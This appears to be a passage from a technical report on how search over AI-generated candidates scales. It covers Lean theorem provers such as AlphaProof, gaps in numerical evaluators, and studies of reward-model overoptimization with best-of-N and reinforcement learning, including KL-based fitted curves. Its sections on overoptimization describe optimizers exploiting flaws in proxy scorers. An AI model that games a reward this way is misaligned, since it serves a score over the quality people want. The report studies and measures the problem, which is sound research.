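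Sample count can be a poor measure of how much computation a search uses, because samples vary in length. The largest DeepSeek model can write a proof directly, using about 760 tokens on average, or reason first and use about 6,750. It solved 78.3% of miniF2F with 8,192 direct attempts per problem and 82.4% with 32 attempts that included reasoning. The direct search made 256 times as many attempts but used only almost 30 times as many tokens, about 6.2 million per problem compared with about 216,000.

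More recent provers are agents that call a large model many times, so a wasted attempt costs more. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) found that giving every problem the same number of steps is very inefficient. It proposes a router that monitors each proof attempt and adjusts the effort to cut attempts that are unlikely to help.

### Learned guidance with exact acceptance

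AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, relies heavily on a learned score in its search, but that score does not determine what counts as a proof. It builds proofs from tactics, which are short commands that transform what remains to be proved. Each position in the search is a list of current assumptions and remaining goals. Hubert and colleagues describe a network with 3 billion parameters that takes a position and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

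In each cycle of the search, the program starts from the theorem and moves down the tree of positions it has already explored, choosing a tactic at each one. It favors tactics that lead to positions it estimates are close to a finished proof, and gives a bonus to tactics it has rarely tried. A position estimated to need T more tactics has a value of 0.99^(T−1), which is 0.91 for 10 tactics and 0.61 for 50.

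When the program reaches an unexplored position, the network generates six tactics and Lean runs them. The program discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same position, which avoids some of the repetition in plain sampling. It then passes the new position's estimate back up the path to guide later choices. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them must be proved, and the program concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

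Suppose position A is a dead end and position B is five tactics from a proof, but the network estimates 10 tactics for A and 50 for B. The program will spend most of its early effort on A, and if the budget runs out before the bonus for neglected tactics leads it to B, it will report no proof. The wrong estimates cannot create a false proof, because the search at A never produces a complete proof for Lean to accept.

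The search can also miss a proof if the right tactic is not among the first six suggested, because the program cannot use that tactic until it samples more at that position. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, this happens after about 2,150 visits to the position. In a search of 4,000 cycles, at most one position at each depth can receive that many.

After the search, the standard Lean program independently checks the complete proof, and another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms. AlphaProof's search environment uses a special axiom to temporarily mark unfinished goals as done, so without the final check, a bug in that environment could let an incomplete proof through.

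Snell and colleagues' beam search on MATH also used a learned score to choose steps, but it had no exact checker at the end, so the scorer's errors could lead to a wrong final answer. A developer who has both a good learned score and an exact checker can safely use the score to guide the search, as long as they accept only results that pass the checker.

Exact checking also lets AlphaProof eliminate wrong answers. Some problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. A Gemini model generated 500 guesses for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. It still had to prove a remaining guess to confirm that it was correct. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest of the competition.

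### How AlphaProof improves with computation

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof at budgets from two minutes to 500 days per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip. At budgets up to 12 hours, the program only searched. At larger budgets, it also trained on hundreds of thousands of variants of each target problem, a step labeled test-time training in the table. The IMO column covers 258 past problems outside geometry, and the Putnam column covers 189 problems held out of training.

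| Computation per problem | Method | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computation grows 360,000-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom. Each tenfold increase added an average of about 4.5 points on the IMO problems and about 5 on the Putnam problems. Hubert and colleagues credit test-time training with solving problems that search alone could not. But the table does not compare the two methods at equal computation, because the search-only results stop at 12 hours.

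The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Success on IMO number theory rose from 38.6% to 75.7% over the whole range, but combinatorics rose only from 11.2% to 20.3%, which is less than the average gain.

The miniF2F success rate drops slightly, from 97.7% at 12 hours to 97.5% at 50 days, a difference of about half a problem. Geometry on the Putnam test drops more, from 39.5% to 30.0%, or about two of 20 problems. Neither drop contradicts the proof that success cannot fall, because the 50-day result comes from a new search by a retrained network, not from a longer run of the 12-hour search. The retrained network can miss proofs that the old one found. Keeping every proof from both searches would have prevented the declines.

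For classical geometry, Google DeepMind built a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. A language model suggests additions to the diagram, such as an extra point or line, and a symbolic program uses fixed rules to derive what follows. The system shares results among several search trees. A poor suggestion wastes time, but the proof contains only steps that the symbolic program derived. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first version, and that it solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds. The developers changed the model, the symbolic program and the search together, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain came from more search.

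### Numerical evaluators with gaps

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects with good numerical properties, such as an arrangement of points or a function that satisfies an inequality with a better constant. A language model edits programs that construct such objects, an evaluator scores each object, and the best programs serve as starting points for further edits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied it to 67 problems, usually taking at most a few hours to set one up. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including bounds for the finite-field Kakeya problem.

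The best score in such a search never falls, but that doesn't tell us when to stop. An evaluator scores the object it is given but cannot show that no better one exists. If the score stops rising at the best known value, the search may have reached the true optimum, or it may be stuck at the same suboptimal value as earlier mathematicians.

A more serious problem arises when the evaluator only approximates the mathematical condition. Many problems require an inequality to hold at every point of an interval, but a simple program can test only finitely many points. Suppose the rules require a function to be nonnegative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, but it equals −1 halfway between neighboring points.

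A person is unlikely to propose this function by accident, but a search for high scores will favor functions that dip below zero between the tested points if the dips raise the score. A longer search has more chances to find them. The proof that the best score cannot fall still holds, but only for the score the evaluator computes. The real quality of the object the search keeps can collapse while its computed score rises. This is overoptimization, even though the scorer contains no neural network.

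One remedy is a stricter check that bounds the function over whole intervals, so that it cannot miss a dip between test points. To restore the guarantee, the program must apply this check to every candidate that might become the new best. If it checks only the object with the highest approximate score, a longer search can replace a valid object with an invalid one and end with no valid result. The approximate score can still guide the search, as AlphaProof's estimates do, but if it is badly flawed, most of the search will go toward objects that the strict check rejects.

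### Mistranslated statements

For a Lean prover, the gap usually lies between the informal problem and its formal statement. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The identity (n − 1) + 1 = n holds for every integer, but if the translator makes n a natural number, it fails at n = 0, where the left side equals 1. A translation can also introduce contradictory assumptions by mistake. If it requires x to be both greater than 3 and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about x.

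Hubert and colleagues found provably false statements and statements with contradictory assumptions in the original miniF2F, and corrected them before testing. They also found and reported mistranslations in PutnamBench. False statements make a prover look weaker than it is because they can't be proved, while contradictory assumptions can inflate its score because any conclusion follows from them.

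False statements also make up a growing share of the unsolved problems as a search gets longer. If five of 100 statements are false and a prover has solved 90 of the 95 true ones, half of the ten still unsolved are false. Lin and colleagues report that when people examined a sample of unsolved problems from an existing training set, more than 80% were mistranslated. A flat curve near the top of a benchmark may therefore mean that the remaining statements cannot be proved. Reading some of them would be an easy way to check before running a longer search.

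Automatic translation raises the risk. Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translation system produced a correct statement on its first try for 60% of 50 past IMO problems, but for only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. Its mistakes did little harm during training, because a wrong translation is still a formal problem the prover can practice on. For the competition itself, experts translated the problems by hand, but they failed to produce a correct version of one combinatorics problem within the first day.

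Searching over translations and proofs together would be much riskier. Suppose a system writes a new translation for each attempt and stops at the first proof that Lean accepts. If 2% of its attempts prove an easy but wrong statement and 0.1% prove the intended one, a long enough run will almost certainly end with a valid proof, but that proof will be of the intended theorem less than 5% of the time. More search cannot improve that share, because Lean accepts valid proofs of either statement. Choosing the statement before the search, having someone who understands the problem read it, and keeping it unchanged removes this source of error from the search.

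### The large searches of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026), the result is a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reported that the company used thousands of AI agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

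This search shows that a very large computing budget can succeed when a computer can check the result, but not how the chance of success grows with the budget. We don't know whether 1,000 agents would also have found the proof, or how many equally large searches on other problems failed. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the search, because a good starting idea can help more than adding more agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

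The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows diminishing returns more clearly. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. The record stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic announced curves of rank 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Anthropic's model Claude beat the record in days.

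Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported in November that searchers had since found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31, but only three of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, one of the searchers, estimates that those three came from about 10^19 candidates, even though he and the others were looking where they expected high ranks.

The checks on these curves prove only a lower bound on the rank. Exhibiting 32 independent solutions shows that a curve's rank is at least 32, but showing that it is no higher is much harder. When the first of the three curves appeared in October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, noted that its rank was exactly 32 only if two unproved conjectures held. Further search can therefore raise the record but not lower it.

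All the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. For years only one such surface was useful, but since August Li has found several others. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and that the mathematicians involved see no sign of a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. Searching another 10^19 curves might turn up one of rank 33, but finding none would not prove that no such curve exists.

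## Measuring where a learned reward model stops helping

Extra candidates can't hurt when a search ends with an exact check of the right property, but they can when it relies on a learned reward model. The harm may begin at a dozen candidates or only at numbers far too large to use in practice. To find where it begins, researchers increase the amount of search step by step and compare the reward model's score with a more trustworthy one.

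### Early observations

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarizer to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The researchers varied this penalty to see how much they could optimize for the reward model's score before it became unreliable, and asked labelers to compare each version's summaries with ones people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

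The project's reward models had some flaws. For example, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-N with up to 2,048 summaries per post. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE involves no learning, and a computer can calculate it without error, but it still misdirected the search because a summary can share more wording with the human-written one without being better.

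In mathematics, an answer key can replace the labelers. Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier with 6 billion parameters to rank solutions, and accuracy fell when it ranked more than about 400 per problem. They checked the answers against a key, so grading errors cannot explain the decline. Accuracy improved when they chose the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions. The best number of votes was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200, as one would expect if the verifier's worst mistakes are concentrated at the very top of a long ranking.

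These experiments showed that a turning point exists, but not how it depends on the reward model. Measuring that would require a full curve for each of many reward models, and therefore a huge number of human judgments.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its score as the true score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate this gap.

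A generator with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote many responses to each of a broad range of instructions. The proxy chose the response it rated highest, and the gold model scored that response. The researchers first fitted a formula to results from up to 1,000 responses per instruction. They then drew up to 60,000 to test the formula, and it predicted the new results. Average gold scores rose and later fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning.

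The pattern is much less clean for a single question. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge" among ten responses, a description of a tornado among 100, and a definition of a bore hole among 3,000. The gold score rose and fell several times as the number of responses grew, so a developer who tests a handful of prompts may see a curve of almost any shape.

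### KL divergence

The number of draws has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, so Gao and colleagues plotted both methods against KL divergence. If the generator produces output y with probability p(y), and the search or the trained model returns it with probability q(y), then

KL = the average of log(q(y)/p(y)), over outputs y drawn from q.

The logarithm is natural. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical. If every output the search returns is 100 times as likely as before, KL is log 100, or about 4.6.

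For best-of-N, KL depends only on N, provided that no two draws have the same score. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, so the density of u is 1. The best of N draws ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). Best-of-N looks only at scores, so q(y)/p(y) for an output of rank u is the ratio of these densities, N·u^(N−1). Taking the logarithm and averaging gives

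KL = log N + (N − 1) × (the average of log u).

When u has density N·u^(N−1), the average of log u is −1/N. The result is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-N gives a KL of 1.4 with ten draws, 5.9 with a thousand, and 10.0 with 60,000. Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.69. Training can raise KL much further. Stiennon and colleagues trained one summarizer to a KL of 250, which best-of-N would need about 10^109 draws to match.

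This formula is only an upper bound on KL, because a generator can produce the same output more than once. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, after researchers had long treated the formula as always exact. In the paper's simplest example, the generator has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-N can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

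If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long responses. If δ is one in a billion, for example, it is below 0.002 at N = 1,000. The error can be significant for one-word answers, because KL levels off at about 4.6 if the highest-scoring answer has a probability of 1%, however many draws the program makes.

KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gain, and more to reach the same harm. A change in the outputs adds to KL even if it affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

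### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of KL, and let R be the average gold score, shifted so that the generator's own average is zero. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors begin to offset that rise.

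The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The score there is α²/(4β). (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at e times the peak's d, which is about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The researchers acknowledge that this formula must fail very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

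With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N peak is at d = 2.5. KL is then 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

| N | KL | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The peak is very broad. One hundred samples, a fourteenth of the number at the peak, give 94% of the greatest possible gain, the same as 40,000 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so drawing too many candidates on a curve like this one mostly wastes money.

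### What changed the curves

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. For best-of-N, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size, while β fell as the proxy grew.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

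A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the peak stays in the same place for stronger generators.

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

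They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training. If α and β stay constant and k rounds cover equal shares of the distance d, the final score rises by β·d·log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that experiments have also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

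### Drawing a curve from one pool of candidates

The direct way to measure a best-of-N curve is to run a separate search for each N. Gao and colleagues used a method from OpenAI's earlier WebGPT project that uses less compute because it gets every point from one pool of samples.

Draw M candidates for a prompt, record the proxy score and true score of each, and sort them by proxy score from lowest to highest. Now imagine picking N of the M candidates at random. Candidate i wins if the group includes it and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. There are C(i−1, N−1) such groups out of C(M, N), so candidate i gets the weight

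C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N).

The weighted average of the true scores is the estimate for that N. Averaging over prompts gives the curve.

Suppose a pool of four candidates has true scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, in ascending order of proxy score.

| N | Weights of the four candidates | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.25 |
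| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

As N grows, the wrong candidate at the top gets more of the weight, and eventually all of it. If both correct candidates were at the top instead, the estimates would equal those of the pass@k formula, which counts the groups with at least one correct member.

Such a curve is least reliable at large N. The top candidate's weight is N/M, so at N = M the estimate for each prompt depends on a single candidate. At a tenth of the pool size, the top candidate has 10% of the weight and the rest is spread over those just below it. The points also share the same candidates, which makes the curve look smoother than the evidence justifies. If the top candidate in a pool happens to fail, it lowers every estimate at large N, and the result looks just like overoptimization. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts shows how much of a decline could be chance.

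When people provide the true scores, a developer can also use the weights to choose which candidates to have them label. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, the top 50 have over 99% of the weight at N = 100. A developer who only wants to know whether quality is still rising between 100 and 300 draws can have just those 50 labeled.

### The gold model is itself a model

The curves of Gao and colleagues describe how far one neural network agrees with another, and the gold model can score a wrong answer above the correct one. On the riddle about holes and water, it gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48. It gave 0.55 to the wrong answer that the proxy chose from 30,000 responses. That answer describes a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in.

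All the reward models in the experiment belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the gold model and the proxies may well share some faults. A response that exploits a shared fault raises both scores, in which case the real decline starts earlier than the measured one. The gold model may also score unusual but good responses too low, which would make the curve fall where people would see no harm. Gao and colleagues give the similarity between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human judges. They also point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

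The decline also appears when quality is measured without a gold model. Human labelers saw one in the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, and two separate studies of GSM8K found one using answer keys. The exact formula does depend on the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) offers some support for the formula from direct alignment methods, which train a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve d(α − β log d) fit their results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but the judge was GPT-4, which is another model.

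In mathematics, researchers can compare a gold reward model's scores with whether the answers are actually correct. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* plots both for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, using proxy reward models trained on different amounts of data. Open-ended writing, where developers rely on reward models most, has no such check.

### Why many curves only flatten

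Many published best-of-N curves show no decline, including those Brown and colleagues measured up to 10,000 draws. This is consistent with the fitted formula, because a small change in β moves the peak very far. The table keeps α at 1.

| β | Samples at the peak | True score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | about 43 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | about 200 billion | 2.50 |

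With β = 0.1, the curve would rise more and more slowly without reaching its peak within any practical budget. With β = 0.2, an experiment could reach the peak, but it would be hard to detect because the true score falls by only about 0.03 between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. If scores vary from one response to the next with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 1,000 prompts has an error of about the same size, so most experimenters would call the result a plateau. Comparing the same prompts at both values of N reduces the error, but often not by enough.

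This sensitivity is also evidence against a universal limit on the number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the limit at about 64 to 256 samples, after which accuracy supposedly levels off or falls. This happens with some reward models, but in the table, halving β from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the peak from far below that range to far above it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a stronger finding, that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. That cannot hold for every reward model, because in the invented example success never fell when the attractive wrong answers scored below the right ones.

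### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 600 responses, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each one on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

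Each proxy's peak is its highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly linearly with √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a linear fit in √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in m. Under this relationship, returns diminish severely, because increasing m from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log m) by only 40%.

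The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for a logarithm of some kind. With the smallest proxies, log m fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two, but the square root did significantly better with the larger proxies and noise-free labels. If the square root is right, another hundredfold increase in data would add 59% of the improvement already observed, compared with 74% if the plain logarithm is right.

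The same rule held, though a little less precisely, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. It also held when they replaced best-of-N with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The smallest data sets fall on the same line as the others, so there is little sign of the 2,000-comparison threshold that Gao and colleagues reported.

Aouad and colleagues arrived at this rule using a simple mathematical model. If the true scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two separate limits apply to the average gain from selection.

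The first limit on gains comes from staying close to the generator. A selection rule with KL divergence K from the generator gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why gains initially grow with the square root of KL.

The second limit comes from a lack of data. A set of m comparisons involves at most 2m responses and gives no information about any others. At best, one can choose the highest-quality response among those of the 2m that suit the prompt. If a fraction p of them do, the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pm)), by a standard bound on the largest of several normal draws. The lower of the two limits applies, so at some point more search stops helping unless there is more data.

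For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1. Together, the paper's upper and lower bounds suggest that the useful number of candidates grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of comparisons and at most in proportion to it. This would help in planning a search, but the reported fits concern the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs. The mathematical model also omits the ability of real reward models to generalize to responses that appear in no comparison, as the proxies in this experiment did on all 128 test prompts. The true scores were not normally distributed either, at least on the four prompts the researchers examined. The good fit is therefore an empirical finding from one gold model and one generator, and the researchers say a test with human preferences is still to come.

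### Choosing between reward models

Drawing a full curve for every available reward model takes a lot of resources, so developers usually consult a benchmark. A typical benchmark measures how often the reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between this accuracy and the quality of a generator optimized with the reward model. Reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under optimization.

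The invented reward model from the start of the report, which ranks 899 of 900 pairs correctly, would come near the top of any such benchmark. But when one right answer competes with 1,000 wrong ones, at least one wrong answer will outscore it about two-thirds of the time. Best-of-N with a large N depends almost entirely on the highest scores, whereas pairs test the whole range. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly objects that comparing average proxy and gold scores can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses, and proposes comparing the full distributions of the two scores.

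Tests that resemble the search better predict how well a reward model will guide it. The slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* report that, on a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt improves a benchmark more than adding prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* presents RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one solution with many others. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimization, while scores on RewardBench, an existing benchmark, correlated only weakly.

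Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks predict the results of optimization poorly. They used the degree of overoptimization to study how to design a better benchmark, but they advise against making low overoptimization the goal in itself. A scorer that ranks candidates at random never overoptimizes, because the true score of its picks stays at the generator's average for every N, yet it is useless. The height of the peak in true score therefore matters as well as what happens after it.

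## Scoring the same candidates both ways

The success curves for Lean provers and for reward models come from different generators working on different problems. If one curve keeps rising and another peaks at 1,000 samples, the difference may come from the scorers, the generators, or the difficulty of the problems. A fair comparison draws one set of candidates for each problem, has each scorer choose from that set, and grades all the choices the same way.

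### Changing only the scorer

Sharing the candidates also removes much of the noise. Suppose two scorers choose from the same samples on 500 problems, and on 480 of them both succeed or both fail. Only the other 20 can show which scorer is better. If one scorer succeeds on 15 of these and the other on 5, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of learned verifiers for code, uses it because repeating a best-of-N experiment often enough to average out the noise would be impractical.

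In most of these experiments, an answer key or a benchmark's hidden tests stand in for the exact checker. A person with a new word problem has no answer key, so they cannot obtain the success rate the coverage curve shows. For a theorem stated in Lean, however, they can use the same checker that grades the experiment.

Scoring by answer key also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people with olympiad experience grade full solutions to problems with known answers. Requiring a valid argument as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and OpenAI's o3's by almost 30%. A selector that scores well against the answer key may therefore be choosing some unsound solutions.

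### Repeated sampling on five tasks

Brown and colleagues established the design for these comparisons in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew many independent samples on five tasks, three of which have automatic checks.

| Task | Problems | What decides correctness | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | Answer key | 10,000 |
| MATH | 128 | Answer key | 10,000 |
| miniF2F problems taken from MATH | 130 | Lean | 10,000 |
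| CodeContests (programming contests) | 140 | Test cases | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite (reported software bugs) | 300 | The project's unit tests | 250 |

Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, attempted the first four tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct used a program that let it read and edit the faulty code, and each sample was a whole session of work. Coverage rose steadily on all five tasks, and with enough samples each model solved more problems than the stronger GPT-4o did in a single attempt.

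The result that attracted the most attention was on SWE-bench Lite, where the share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Sampling a weak model repeatedly could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt per bug fixed 26.7% for $51.

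Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. But all eight Pythia models still had zero coverage after 10,000 samples, so there were no correct solutions for any scorer to select.

The 56% is a coverage figure, because the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts. A developer facing a newly reported bug often has no test that a correct fix must pass. The benchmark's tests were also unreliable for 34 of the 300 bugs, giving different results on the same code from one run to the next. For 30 of those bugs, this happened even with the dataset's own correct fix. Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on the 34 bugs and took the majority result. Leaving these bugs out did not change the trend.

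GSM8K and MATH have no automatic check that a user could run on a new problem, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways to select an answer without the key:

- a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer
- best-of-N with ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked highly on the reasoning part of RewardBench
- a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to its reward score

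All three levelled off at around 100 samples while coverage kept rising.

Most of the solutions that reached the right answer used sound reasoning, which a scorer could have recognized. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions from the smaller Llama model that matched the answer key on GSM8K problems, and the reasoning was sound in 96 of them. Three of the other nine received credit for matching a wrong answer in the key, all on the same problem. The larger Llama model never matched that answer in 10,000 tries.

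### When a selector stops gaining and when it gets worse

A selector's success rate is the product of two numbers:

success(N) = coverage(N) × a(N),

where a(N) is the share of covered problems on which the selector returns a right answer. With an exact checker, a(N) is always 1.

For the selector that improved most on MATH, a(N) fell from 49% at 100 samples (40.50/82.9) to 42% at 10,000 (41.41/98.44). The selector chose correctly on a smaller share of the problems it could have solved, but its overall success rate did not fall.

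The extra samples could have lowered a(N) without doing harm. The newly covered problems had no right answer among 100 samples, and a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples is hard to pick out. Coverage rose by about 20 of 128 problems and success by about one. The selector may have kept all its earlier successes and added one, or it may have gained ten problems and lost nine, in which case the extra candidates turned some right answers into wrong ones. The averages fit both cases, and distinguishing them requires counting the problems gained and lost between the two budgets.

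Majority voting can steadily reduce success on some problems even as the benchmark average rises. Suppose 30% of a generator's samples for a problem give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but as more samples are added, the vote settles on the wrong answer and success falls toward zero. If the two shares are reversed, success climbs from 40% toward 100%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, average success rises from 35% to about 50% and then levels off.

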